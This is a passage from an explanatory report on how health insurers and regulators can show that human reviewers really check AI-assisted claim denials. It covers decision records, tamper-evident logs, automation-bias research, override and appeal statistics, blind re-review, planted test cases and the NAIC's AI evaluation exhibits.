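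| Care elsewhere | Blank | Safe. She climbed six stairs alone on day 15 (therapist, page 12), and a home therapist can start on day 18 |
| Contrary evidence | Blank | The surgeon wants another week because she fell on day 6. She has not fallen since a change of medication on day 7 (nurses, page 4) |
| Change since approval | Blank | On admission she needed wound care and therapy every day |
| Letter | "Not medically necessary" | Cites section 7.3, gives both findings, answers the surgeon and explains how to appeal |

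The strong record contains facts about the patient that she can contest. If her wound was still open on day 15, she can disprove the first finding by sending a photograph. Code M4 contains no fact about her, so she has no finding to dispute.

Even the strong record does not prove that Dr Lee read the documents she had open for 23 minutes. If software chose which pages to show her, she may never have seen a worrying note on page 40, so the record should also list the documents she did not open. Although the software hid its forecast until 10:22, she could see that the plan had approved exactly 16 days and could easily guess where that number came from.

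The record also does not prove that Dr Lee was right. Another rehabilitation physician might think that a woman who fell ten days ago should stay another week. An insurer would need to look at many files to learn whether Dr Lee ever rejects a forecast.

### Storing and replaying a decision

To produce the strong record, the insurer has to save the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time of the decision. Knight writes that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a claim, but far fewer can show exactly what data, rules and recommendation existed at that moment. She gives no figures, and the company behind the article sells software to health plans, but the claim is plausible because insurers keep eligibility, contracts, prices and coverage rules in separate systems and update them constantly. A record that points to those systems will show today's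 values rather than those used in the decision. Knight recommends keeping dated versions of each and making them searchable by decision.

The insurer also needs to show that nobody changed the record later. One method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single word in the file produces a different hash. In a tamper-evident log, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits Dr Lee's findings a year later, her entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next entry, and anyone who checks the log can find the mismatch.

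An insurer that controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after the edit, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. Even then, the chain shows only that an entry has not changed since someone made it. If an assistant used Dr Lee's password, the log will preserve the false entry. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded, a weakness it shares with the PxDx letters that Cigna used as proof.

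With the inputs and versions saved, an insurer can replay the software's part of the decision by running the old version on the old data and checking that the output matches. A rules engine should match exactly. A predictive model should match, apart from tiny rounding differences, if the insurer kept the model and its settings. A language model may write different text from the same input, so the insurer also has to save the original text. If a vendor runs the model, the contract must stop the vendor from deleting old versions.

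If the patient's lawyer suspects that the forecast ignored the patient's fall, an expert can also replay the model with and without the fall and compare the results. Nobody can test Dr Lee's decision this way, because if the plan asks her a year later to decide the case again, she will know that the patient is suing.

### Recording the reviewer's view first

The best evidence that a finding was the reviewer's own is that she wrote it down before she knew what the software recommended. The system opens the file with the recommendation hidden. The reviewer records a finding on each element of the criterion and a provisional decision. The system locks these entries and then displays the recommendation. She can then change her decision, but she has to give a reason, and both versions stay in the record.

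If the reviewer's first view matches the software's, the insurer can show that she did not simply copy it. If she changes her mind, a specific reason, such as "The software found a therapist's note I had missed," helps show that she still used her own judgment. "Changed to match recommendation" would be an admission that she deferred to the software.

Having reviewers record a first view before they see the software's recommendation takes time, and it gives up some of the software's help when that help might be most useful. An insurer can reduce these drawbacks by letting the software find and sort the documents while hiding its conclusion. The method is also easy to defeat. A busy reviewer can type "deny" as a first view after ten seconds, or she may guess the recommendation from the fact that the file reached her. A summary that lists every sign of recovery before any sign of trouble also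 effectively recommends a denial. Where the insurer cannot hide the recommendation, it should at least record what the reviewer saw and when.

### When software drafts the reasons

Software that writes the reviewer's explanation creates a harder problem, because it can fix nearly every defect in Anthem's file without anyone considering the patient's case more carefully. An insurer can instruct a language model to quote the plan, make a finding on all four discharge conditions, cite pages and respond to each treating clinician. A reviewer who clicks "deny" at 10:36 could have a thorough explanation by 10:37. Because the letter goes out the same day, the rule against late reasons would not apply, even though the software wrote the reasons after the decision.

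Judges in cases like *T.E.* look at whether the stated reasons make sense and match the evidence, and they have not usually had to ask who came up with those reasons. Before drafting software, a detailed explanation was some evidence of work because a person had to write it. Cigna sent Roggenkamp the same short statement each time, and Anthem used the same sentence in both appeal letters. This repetition made it easier to doubt that anyone had considered the appeals. A model can now word a thousand letters differently with little human effort, so varied and specific letters no longer show much about the reviewer.

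An edit history helps to a degree. It saves each version of the text, showing what the software wrote, what the reviewer changed and when. Suppose the draft of Dr Lee's reasons said that the patient had not fallen, and Dr Lee corrected it to say that the patient fell on day 6. That is good evidence that Dr Lee read the nurses' notes, since the draft did not contain that fact. Changing "utilise" to "use" shows only that she read that sentence.

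An unedited draft doesn't show whether the reviewer checked every line and found it correct or approved it unread. If an insurer responds by requiring edits, reviewers will make cosmetic ones. The edit history can also miss work done elsewhere, such as a phone call to the surgeon or notes on paper.

The order of the work is more informative than the number of edits. If Dr Lee records her findings and page references first, and software then turns them into a readable letter, the history shows that the substance came from her. If the software drafts the findings and she approves them, the insurer has evidence only that she approved them. The insurer should then keep the original draft, the instructions given to the software and the documents it used, because a model told to "explain why the stay should end" will produce reasons for ending it whether or not they were the real reasons for the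 decision.

### Cost and box-ticking

If a careful record adds 20 minutes to each denial, an insurer with 10,000 denials a year would need about 3,300 extra hours of reviewer time, or roughly two more full-time doctors. If Cigna had spent 20 minutes on each of the 300,000 PxDx denials alleged over two months, it would have needed 100,000 hours. For a cheap blood test, 20 minutes of a doctor's time would cost more than paying the bill. Keeping a copy of every medical record a reviewer opens also gives the insurer more private data to protect.

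These burdens are a good reason to match the length of the record to the stakes. An approval needs only a short record, and so does a refusal that rests on one clear fact, such as an expired policy. For a cheap test with a mismatched code, the insurer could ask the clinic to correct the code before anyone makes a medical judgment. A decision to send a patient home from a nursing facility warrants a longer record, because twenty minutes is little time compared with a week of care, and the reviewer should be spending most of it on the file anyway.

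Weak records can also be expensive. A family sued UnitedHealthcare over $109,063.50 in mental health benefits for their daughter and won on appeal. In January, a magistrate judge recommended that the insurer pay about $87,600 in interest and the family's legal fees, which far exceeded the benefits (Sessions, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Decries Anthem Residential Treatment Denial as Arbitrary and Capricious*). But most members never sue, and Roggenkamp and T.E. won only a new decision from the company that had refused them. An insurer that counted only its own legal costs might reasonably conclude that weak records are cheaper, so members probably can't rely on lawsuits alone to improve the records.

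The other common objection is that reviewers will fill in any form mechanically, and they often will if the form requires only ticks. A reviewer can tick "patient safe at lower level of care" on every file, and nobody can easily prove her wrong from the tick alone. If the form requires the fact and the page, she has to write something like "climbed six stairs alone, therapist, page 12", and anyone with the file can check page 12. She can still invent the entry or let software fill it in, but the patient, an auditor or a judge can then find a false entry.

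## Do reviewers correct the software, and how can an insurer measure it?

Dr Lee's record covers one patient, so to find out whether its reviewers correct the software, an insurer has to look at many cases, including some that the software got wrong. Researchers run such tests mostly on doctors and students reading scans and tissue samples. Insurers usually have simpler figures, such as minutes per case, override rates and the share of appeals that succeed.

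### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a test in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell above or below a threshold of 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

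The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of them, for example, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 38 of the 140 cases where it was wrong, or 27%.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, calls theirs the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the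 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. So an insurer that proves its medical director has 20 years of practice has shown that she is less likely than a novice to follow a bad recommendation, but not that she usually rejects one. The percentages probably don't carry over to insurance, or even to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and gave wrong advice far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

Advice that is mostly right still helps people on average. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compares how well people read X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). At those rates, the AI would raise the whole group's accuracy unless it was wrong in about three-quarters of cases or more. That is a good reason to give reviewers software,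 but it does little to support an insurer's claim that a person checks the software, because a check matters only when the software is wrong.

Software that writes text raises the same problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. The article also distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the software did not prompt them. An insurance reviewer makes an omission error if she never looks for the nurse's note about a fall because a software-made extract left it out.

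These results fit earlier research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

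Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about health care in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint article in *The Lancet* that reports no new experiment. They call human oversight "symbolic reassurance" and blame this partly on working conditions that leave clinicians unable to question the software's output. Their most useful proposal for insurance is to move liability from the clinician to the organisations that design and deploy the tool, since a medical director with 200 files in her queue did not choose her workload.

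### What helps reviewers catch errors

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers insurers some support. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of those nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make judgments in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Medical directors are experts doing their own job, so they may do better than the worst experiments suggest.

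The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly. An insurer therefore has to show that its reviewers do have one. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report on Medicare Advantage, quotes internal CVS emails about sending fewer "unnecessary" cases to doctors. The investigators read the emails as tying the success of that effort to how often the doctors denied the cases they did receive, which could add to the pressure to deny. A doctor in that position has expertise but also a reason to agree with a recommended denial.

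The effort a correction takes also affects how often people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Claims systems often make it easier to agree than to disagree. If a reviewer can accept a denial with one click but needs a written explanation and a supervisor's approval to reject it, the insurer should expect few rejections. The insurer could ask reviewers for the same finding and page reference whether they accept or reject the denial.

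Showing reviewers the software's reasons seems to be a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify. A link to the exact page of the nurses' notes would probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph explaining the model's figure of 16 days.

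Software sometimes clearly improves a person's work. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports a gain of 42.6 points among emergency specialists on subtle cases of collapsed lung. It also notes that junior doctors gain most from a correct alert and may suffer most from a wrong one. A collapsed lung is fairly definite, and a doctor can look for it again once the software has pointed to it. It is harder to confirm by a second look whether a patient can safely go home on day 17.

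The Senate investigators also obtained evidence about insurance reviewers. UnitedHealthcare tested two tools in 2021. One pointed reviewers to important evidence in the file and cut the average review by six to ten minutes. In its minutes, the company described this tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial" and made the doctor or nurse responsible for verifying the evidence. The other tool separated requests it could approve automatically from those that needed a person. In testing, reviews became faster and denials rose. In the minutes, the company attributed the extra denials to unfavorable evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

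That could be true, since software can find a page that a nurse overlooked. But the same two changes would appear if reviewers had started to treat a request's arrival in their queue as a reason to deny it. UnitedHealthcare could have distinguished between these explanations by giving a sample of the extra denials to doctors who did not know what the model had done.

### Time per case

Time is the easiest figure to collect, and a short enough time proves that a reviewer did not read the file. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs about 96 minutes to read 80 pages of 300 words each. If the log shows four minutes, she did not read the whole file, though she may have read the two pages that mattered. A time of 1.2 seconds, the average alleged against Cigna, is too short to read anything.

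A long review time proves much less, because a file can stay open while the reviewer answers email. More time may not stop reviewers from deferring to the software either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgments roughly 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. This is weak evidence, based on only 38 such mistakes, but it suggests that an insurer could double its review times and still have reviewers who follow bad advice.

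Average review times can also mislead. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each of 90 files and an hour on each of ten others, her average is about six minutes. The insurer should instead report how many reviews were shorter than a minimum it set in advance for that type of case.

An outsider can check the reported times against staffing. Ten doctors who each work 1,700 hours a year work 17,000 hours in total, so if they issue 200,000 denials, they cannot have averaged more than about five minutes on each. According to the Senate report, in January 2019 CVS expected its Medicare Advantage division to receive 16% more requests that year for certain kinds of advance approval, while the clinical team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each person would have had about 28% more requests to review. CVS was planning automation, so the real increase may have been smaller,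 but the projection is a good reason to ask what happened to review times.

### Override rates

Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials and reviewers overrule 20 of those recommendations, an override rate of 2%. Very different insurers could report the same rate.

| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 120 |
| Recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 |
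| Wrong denials sent to customers | 0 | 100 |

A higher override rate would not prove that reviewers correct the software, because they can also reject recommendations that were right. The insurer also has some freedom in what it counts as an override. If the software recommends refusing 14 therapy sessions and the reviewer allows one, the insurer could record an override even though the patient was refused the other 13. The rate can help in a dispute like SCHUFA's, over how closely people follow a score, but it is weak evidence that they were right to follow it.

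Changes in the override rate, and differences between reviewers, can be more informative than its level. If an insurer assigns files at random and one doctor rejects 8% of recommendations while another rejects none, the two are probably applying the criterion differently. If a faulty update doubles the software's errors and the override rate stays at 2%, the reviewers are not catching the additional errors.

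Forecasts are a special case because an insurer can estimate how often reviewers should depart from them. Since about half of patients need more days than an accurate forecast predicts, reviewers who look at each patient's condition should extend roughly half the stays. If they extend only 5%, either the forecasts are far too long or the reviewers are following them. The Senate report describes a naviHealth document that projected 16.6 days of care for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. One match could be a coincidence, but a company that makes thousands of these decisions can count how often its denials match the forecast.

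### Appeals and the 90% figure

The best-known number in this field comes from the *Lokken* complaint against UnitedHealth, which alleges that the insurer reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that about 0.2% of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that social media posts have turned this into a "90% error rate" for the AI, but the figure covers only appealed denials.

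Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 0.2% of them, and 90% of those appeals succeed. The insurer reverses 18 of the 20 appealed denials, and nobody looks again at the other 9,980. The number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18, if all 9,980 were right, to 9,998, if all of them were wrong. Appeals data can't narrow that range without an assumption about the people who did not appeal.

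Someone who uses 90% as the error rate for all 10,000 denials assumes that the 20 appealed cases were typical. The insurer would make the opposite mistake if it used 0.18%, or 18 reversals in 10,000 denials, because it would be assuming that every patient who gave up, went home or paid the bill agreed with the denial.

Official figures for Medicare Advantage leave nearly as much room for interpretation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 companies, which together cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed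 (2026).

| Denials | Source | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of all denials | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth denials in *Lokken* | Plaintiffs' allegation | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | KFF | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | HHS OIG | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 17.1% to 99.1% |

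The last two columns are calculated from the others, and KFF counts partly successful appeals as successes. The lower ends of the ranges also assume that every reversal corrected a mistake. KFF points out that a request may have lacked a document that arrived with the appeal, in which case the first reviewer could have applied the criterion properly to the file she had.

Missing documents are a less convincing explanation for the nursing-facility figures. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of those requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. When members appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. If incomplete hospital files caused nearly all these denials, naviHealth should have been able to ask for the missing documents before refusing patients who were waiting to leave hospital. HHS OIG concluded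 that insurers had initially denied some members necessary care, and it raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

Reversal rates for other kinds of care are lower. In a companion report, HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association. Insurers' rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. An insurer with a 14% rate might decide carefully the first time, or its appeal reviewers might defer to their colleagues.

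According to Connole, the insurers' association, AHIP, objected that HHS OIG had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care. Such variations are a reason for plans to review admissions, but they do not explain why plans reversed almost every refusal that a patient challenged.

Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. KFF found that the success rate for appeals was lowest at Kaiser (51.0%) and highest at Centene (95.5%). Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so many disagreements may end before anyone files an appeal.

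An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. The Senate report describes a UnitedHealthcare working group that in December 2022 discussed using machine learning to identify denials likely to be appealed. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision early, but the investigators suspected that the group might correct those denials and leave other wrong ones in place. At Humana, a lead medical director recommended changes to letter templates that would help the company "uphold a denial on appeal". Clearer letters are good for patients, but better wording can also help an insurer defend a bad decision.

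### What a random sample found

Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those people appeal. The best official example is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Investigators drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from the nearly 283,000 that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They excluded 70 that fell outside the study. Coding experts checked the remaining 430 against the relevant rules, and physicians read the medical records in 162 of them.

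HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. Insurers had reversed roughly 75% of appealed denials in 2014–2016, so using that rate as the error rate would have overstated the problem several times over. But counting only known reversals would have missed about ten of every 13 wrong denials, because insurers had reversed only 3% of the denials as wrong within three months.

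The 13% comes from at most 250 cases, so by a rough calculation chance alone could have moved it four or five points either way. The method may also have favoured the insurers. If the first physician thought a service was necessary, three physicians discussed the case before reaching a conclusion. If she agreed with the insurer, the case normally ended there. The panel could therefore correct her when she wrongly called a service necessary, but usually not when she wrongly called it unnecessary. The reviewers also knew that every case was a denial and which rule the insurer had cited.

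A larger dispute was over whether insurers could apply their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a scan, as they had in many of the 13%. CMS told HHS OIG at the time that plans could add criteria that did not contradict Medicare's, so the investigators could not tell whether CMS would have called some of these denials improper. CMS's current coverage rule limits internal criteria, so more of these denials would probably count as improper now.

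### Blind re-review

Blind re-review improves on this method by having a second reviewer decide the same case without seeing the software's output or the first decision. Suppose an insurer draws 300 of its 10,000 denials at random and finds that 15 were wrong. Its estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval (a range that allows for chance in the sampling) of about 3% to 8%. So the insurer probably issued between 300 and 800 wrong denials. From the appeals, it could establish only that the number was between 18 and 9,998.

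The insurer has to preserve each file as it stood on the day of the decision and remove the recommendation, the denial letter and anything that arrived later. It should also mix in approvals, since a reviewer who knows that every file was a denial is not really blind. Including approvals also lets the insurer count wrong approvals as well as wrong denials. According to the Senate report, CVS measured one model's "mistakes" by counting approvals that its staff thought should have been denied. An insurer that counts only those mistakes will adjust its software towards denial.

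Two competent doctors sometimes disagree about a borderline patient, so a disagreement does not prove that the first reviewer was wrong. A panel can settle these cases if it does not know which answer came first. The insurer should report both the number of disagreements and the number of errors the panel confirmed. If the second reviewers disagreed with 36 denials and the panel confirmed 15 errors, the other 21 are a measure of how much room for judgment the criterion leaves.

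Blind re-review of final denials measures the software and the reviewers together. To find out what the reviewers add, the insurer can sample 300 denials that the software recommended, including those the reviewers rejected. If the panel finds that 30 of the recommendations were wrong and the reviewers had rejected 18 of those, the reviewers caught 60% of the errors. With only 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 42% to 75%. If the software is very accurate, the sample might contain only three or four errors, which is too few to estimate how often the reviewers catch them.

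The measurement takes a modest amount of time. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 300 denials takes 100 hours, and adding 150 approvals takes another 50. If 36 disputed files each need 15 minutes from each of three doctors, the panel takes 27 more hours. The insurer also has to reopen the 15 wrong decisions, some of which may concern expensive treatment, and it now has written proof of its own error rate.

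An insurer could game the exercise by choosing the criterion. If the second reviewers apply the company's own rule that patients must have an X-ray first, they will uphold every denial that depended on it, even though the plan contains no such rule. The insurer could also leave out the type of care with the most complaints, or use a tiny sample. An insurer that checks 30 denials and finds no errors could still have an error rate of nearly 10%.

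Another way is to fix the files after learning which ones are in the sample. In a small number of cases, insurers told HHS OIG that they had found errors and reversed denials while preparing files for the investigators. HHS OIG did not count those as ordinary reversals. Correcting the denials was right for the patients, but the first decisions should still count as errors. An outsider should therefore draw the sample and lock the decisions before the insurer sees the list.

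### Planted cases

To measure the reviewers separately, an insurer can add cases to their queues where it already knows the software's recommendation is wrong. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment faced the same kind of test. Suppose two groups of reviewers each get 50 wrong denials mixed in with their ordinary work, and one group catches 45 while the other catches 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their catch rates are about 79% to 96% and 11% to 33%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

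The insurer can then interpret the 2% override rate. Each group rejects 20 of 1,000 real recommendations, and the calculation assumes those 20 were wrong.

| | Group that catches 90% | Group that catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated wrong recommendations in total | 22 | 100 |
| Estimated wrong denials sent to customers | 2 | 80 |

The estimate in the middle row is the number rejected divided by the share caught. It is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. The insurer should therefore give the same 50 files to other reviewers without any recommendation. If they decide 92% correctly and the reviewers who saw the wrong recommendation decide only 20% correctly, the recommendation is causing the errors. If both groups do badly, the cases are hard or the training is poor.

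The insurer also needs planted cases in which the recommendation is right. Without them, a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors and appear to be doing well. Some of the planted errors should test whether reviewers notice omissions. For example, the software's summary could leave out a fall that is recorded in the nurses' notes. A reviewer who relies on the summary will miss it.

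A clinician might take three hours to build a realistic planted case, so 50 would need about 150 hours, plus roughly 17 hours for reviewers to decide them. Real patients wait slightly longer while reviewers work on the planted cases. The system must also stop these cases before they produce a letter or a payment. Errors that a blind re-review finds make good planted cases, once someone has removed the patients' identities, because real software made them and real reviewers missed them.

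Planted cases are easier to game than a random sample. An insurer can plant obvious errors, such as a hip operation denied because the file lists a 78-year-old patient as pregnant, and then report that its reviewers caught 98%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases by their missing claims history, or hear from a manager that this is test week. They should know that tests happen throughout the year but not which files are tests, and someone outside the claims department should choose the errors. Even then, 50 cases spread over ten reviewers give each of them only five, so the result describes the group. An insurer that cites it to defend one doctor's denial still has to show what that doctor did.

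## What do insurance regulators ask to see?

State insurance regulators can demand any data an insurer has on how often its reviewers catch the software's mistakes, which the insurer has little reason to publish. They can also get a list of every claim the insurer denied and choose which files to read, while a customer who appeals sees only her own file.

### How a market conduct examination works

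In a market conduct examination, a state regulator inspects how an insurer treats its customers, from sales and underwriting to complaints and claims. State law typically requires the insurer to open its records to examiners, who may also question its staff under oath. Regulators may examine most of the business or, often after a run of complaints, a single subject such as denied claims.

Examiners generally follow the NAIC's Market Regulation Handbook. They ask for a list of all claims from a set period, draw a random sample and check each file against the handbook's standards. For a denial, they check whether the insurer investigated, answered on time and told the customer which policy term it relied on.

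The handbook sets an error tolerance of 7% for sampled claim files and 10% for files on most other subjects. The tolerance matters because, under the NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices, which many states have copied in some form, an insurer generally breaks the law if it consciously disregards the rules or breaks them so often that the errors amount to a general business practice. If examiners found six errors in 100 sampled denials, the insurer would normally have to correct those six, but the same error rate across 40,000 denials would mean 2,400 bad files. An insurer that mishandles 10% of its denials also has about a one in five chance of staying within the tolerance, with seven or fewer errors in a sample of 100.

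The model law's fines are small for a large company. They run up to $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, or $25,000 and $250,000 if the violations are flagrant and in conscious disregard of the law. States set their own amounts. A regulator can also order the insurer to stop a practice, suspend its licence or press it to reopen old claims, which can cost far more than the fines. If those 2,400 denials averaged $500 each, paying them all would cost $1.2 million.

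The insurer can respond to a draft of the examiners' report. The final report is normally public, but the examiners' working papers are confidential, so a customer might read that 12 of 100 files lacked a proper explanation without learning whether hers was one of them.

### What the NAIC's 2023 bulletin expects

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's regulator can issue as guidance. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* reported that about 24 states had done so by March 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* still put the number at about half the states in October. The bulletin creates no new offence. Its main legal point is that insurance law applies in the same way whether a person, a program or a vendor makes the decision, so an insurer cannot excuse an arbitrary denial by blaming the software or the doctor who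 approved it.

Regulators who have adopted the bulletin expect a written programme for managing AI, with senior managers answerable to the board. They may ask for an inventory of the insurer's models, as well as its test results and vendor contracts. The contracts should let the insurer audit the vendor.

The bulletin treats human involvement mainly as one of five factors an insurer should weigh in deciding how strictly to control a system. The others are the kind of decision, the possible harm to customers, how well the insurer can explain the result and how much it relies on outside suppliers. An insurer may therefore control its software less strictly where a person makes the final decision. That is sensible if the person really checks the software's results, but not if she approves lists of 50 denials with one click. The bulletin sets no minimum for human involvement and does not specify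 what evidence would prove it.

### Exhibits A to D

In 2025, an NAIC working group drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to turn the bulletin into questions for examiners. The group later renamed it the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, and the fifth version went out for comment on August 31, 2026. That version has four optional exhibits that examiners can adapt and add to an ordinary examination.

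| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What it reveals about human review |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business and an inventory of models with their risk levels | How many models make or suggest decisions about customers |
| B | Its AI programme, including governance, testing, vendors and complaints | Whether a person is "in the loop", whether volumes are high, how the insurer finds errors and whether it cut staff |
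| C | Details of each high-risk model, such as its version, purpose, limits and last test | Whether the model automates, augments or only supports decisions |
| D | The data each model uses, such as medical records, aerial images or credit information | Nothing directly |

The questions about volume and staffing in Exhibit B are more useful than the one about a human in the loop, because an examiner can check the answers against each other. Suppose an insurer says that a doctor reviews every denial, that it issues 400,000 denials a year, and that it cut its medical directors from 30 to 12 when it installed the software. Twelve doctors each working 1,700 hours a year would have about three minutes per denial, even if they did nothing else.

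These questions are recent. The version that insurers were marking up in December 2025 asked them to discuss uses of AI that affect consumers but did not mention a human in the loop. The NAIC's staff added the prompts for version 5.0 and revised the exhibit's questions using feedback from a pilot, according to their summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

Exhibit C also covers past regulatory action over a model, including fines, informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans. Regulators do not always publish informal actions, so a regulator may have objected to an insurer's reviews even if a customer finds no public order against the insurer.

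The weakest point in the design is that insurers set the criteria for which models are high-risk, and examiners mostly use Exhibit C for those models. Daniel Mathis, an Iowa regulator, responded to concerns about this by saying that regulators can always ask for more information to understand an insurer's assessment (NAIC, 2025). Another safeguard is that regulators want each model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any controls, including human review. An insurer that rates its denial software "moderate" because a doctor signs every denial has therefore used the wrong measure, and an examiner should be able to see this in the risk assessment.

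### The pilot and the autumn drafts

Twelve states tested the exhibits from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their regulators met almost weekly, according to NAIC (2026). Some used the exhibits in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions, which helped the drafters find unclear ones but makes the answers a poor basis for comparing insurers across states.

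Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. This is an informed impression, not a survey finding. It comes mostly from conversations, and he has not seen much documentation, which AM Best does not formally collect. He thought an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. The Amsterdam judges in the Uber case had looked for similar evidence. One such case proves that a reviewer can overrule the software, but an insurer with 40,000 denials could find one even if its reviewers almost never do so.

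Version 7.0, which followed a two-week comment period on version 6.0 in October, moves closer to testing this. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes three things that examiners should consider about human review:

- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides happen and leave a record;
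- whether she has the experience and qualifications to judge how well the tool performs;
- whether the insurer can show that the review process works, for example with override and escalation rates.

This is much better than asking whether a human is in the loop. The weak part is the override rate, which means little unless the examiner also knows how often the software was wrong.

Examiners would also request documents along with asking questions, so that they need not rely on an insurer's own description of its reviews. The working group rejected proposals for a formal standard of evidence and referred examiners to the existing handbooks on how much to seek. Two states could therefore ask the same insurer for very different amounts of evidence.

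The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting, held November 14 to 17, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). The Legal 500's November 18 article still describes adoption as a plan, so it is unconfirmed whether the meeting approved the document. Adoption would not require any state to use the exhibits.

### Should software that only advises a person count?

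Insurers disputed the scope of the exhibits from the start. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, a letter from the American Council of Life Insurers, Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025) asked regulators to exclude algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions, arguing that these are not AI applications. The council also wanted the questions to cover only direct effects on customers, because including indirect effects would bring in the AI now built into common office products.

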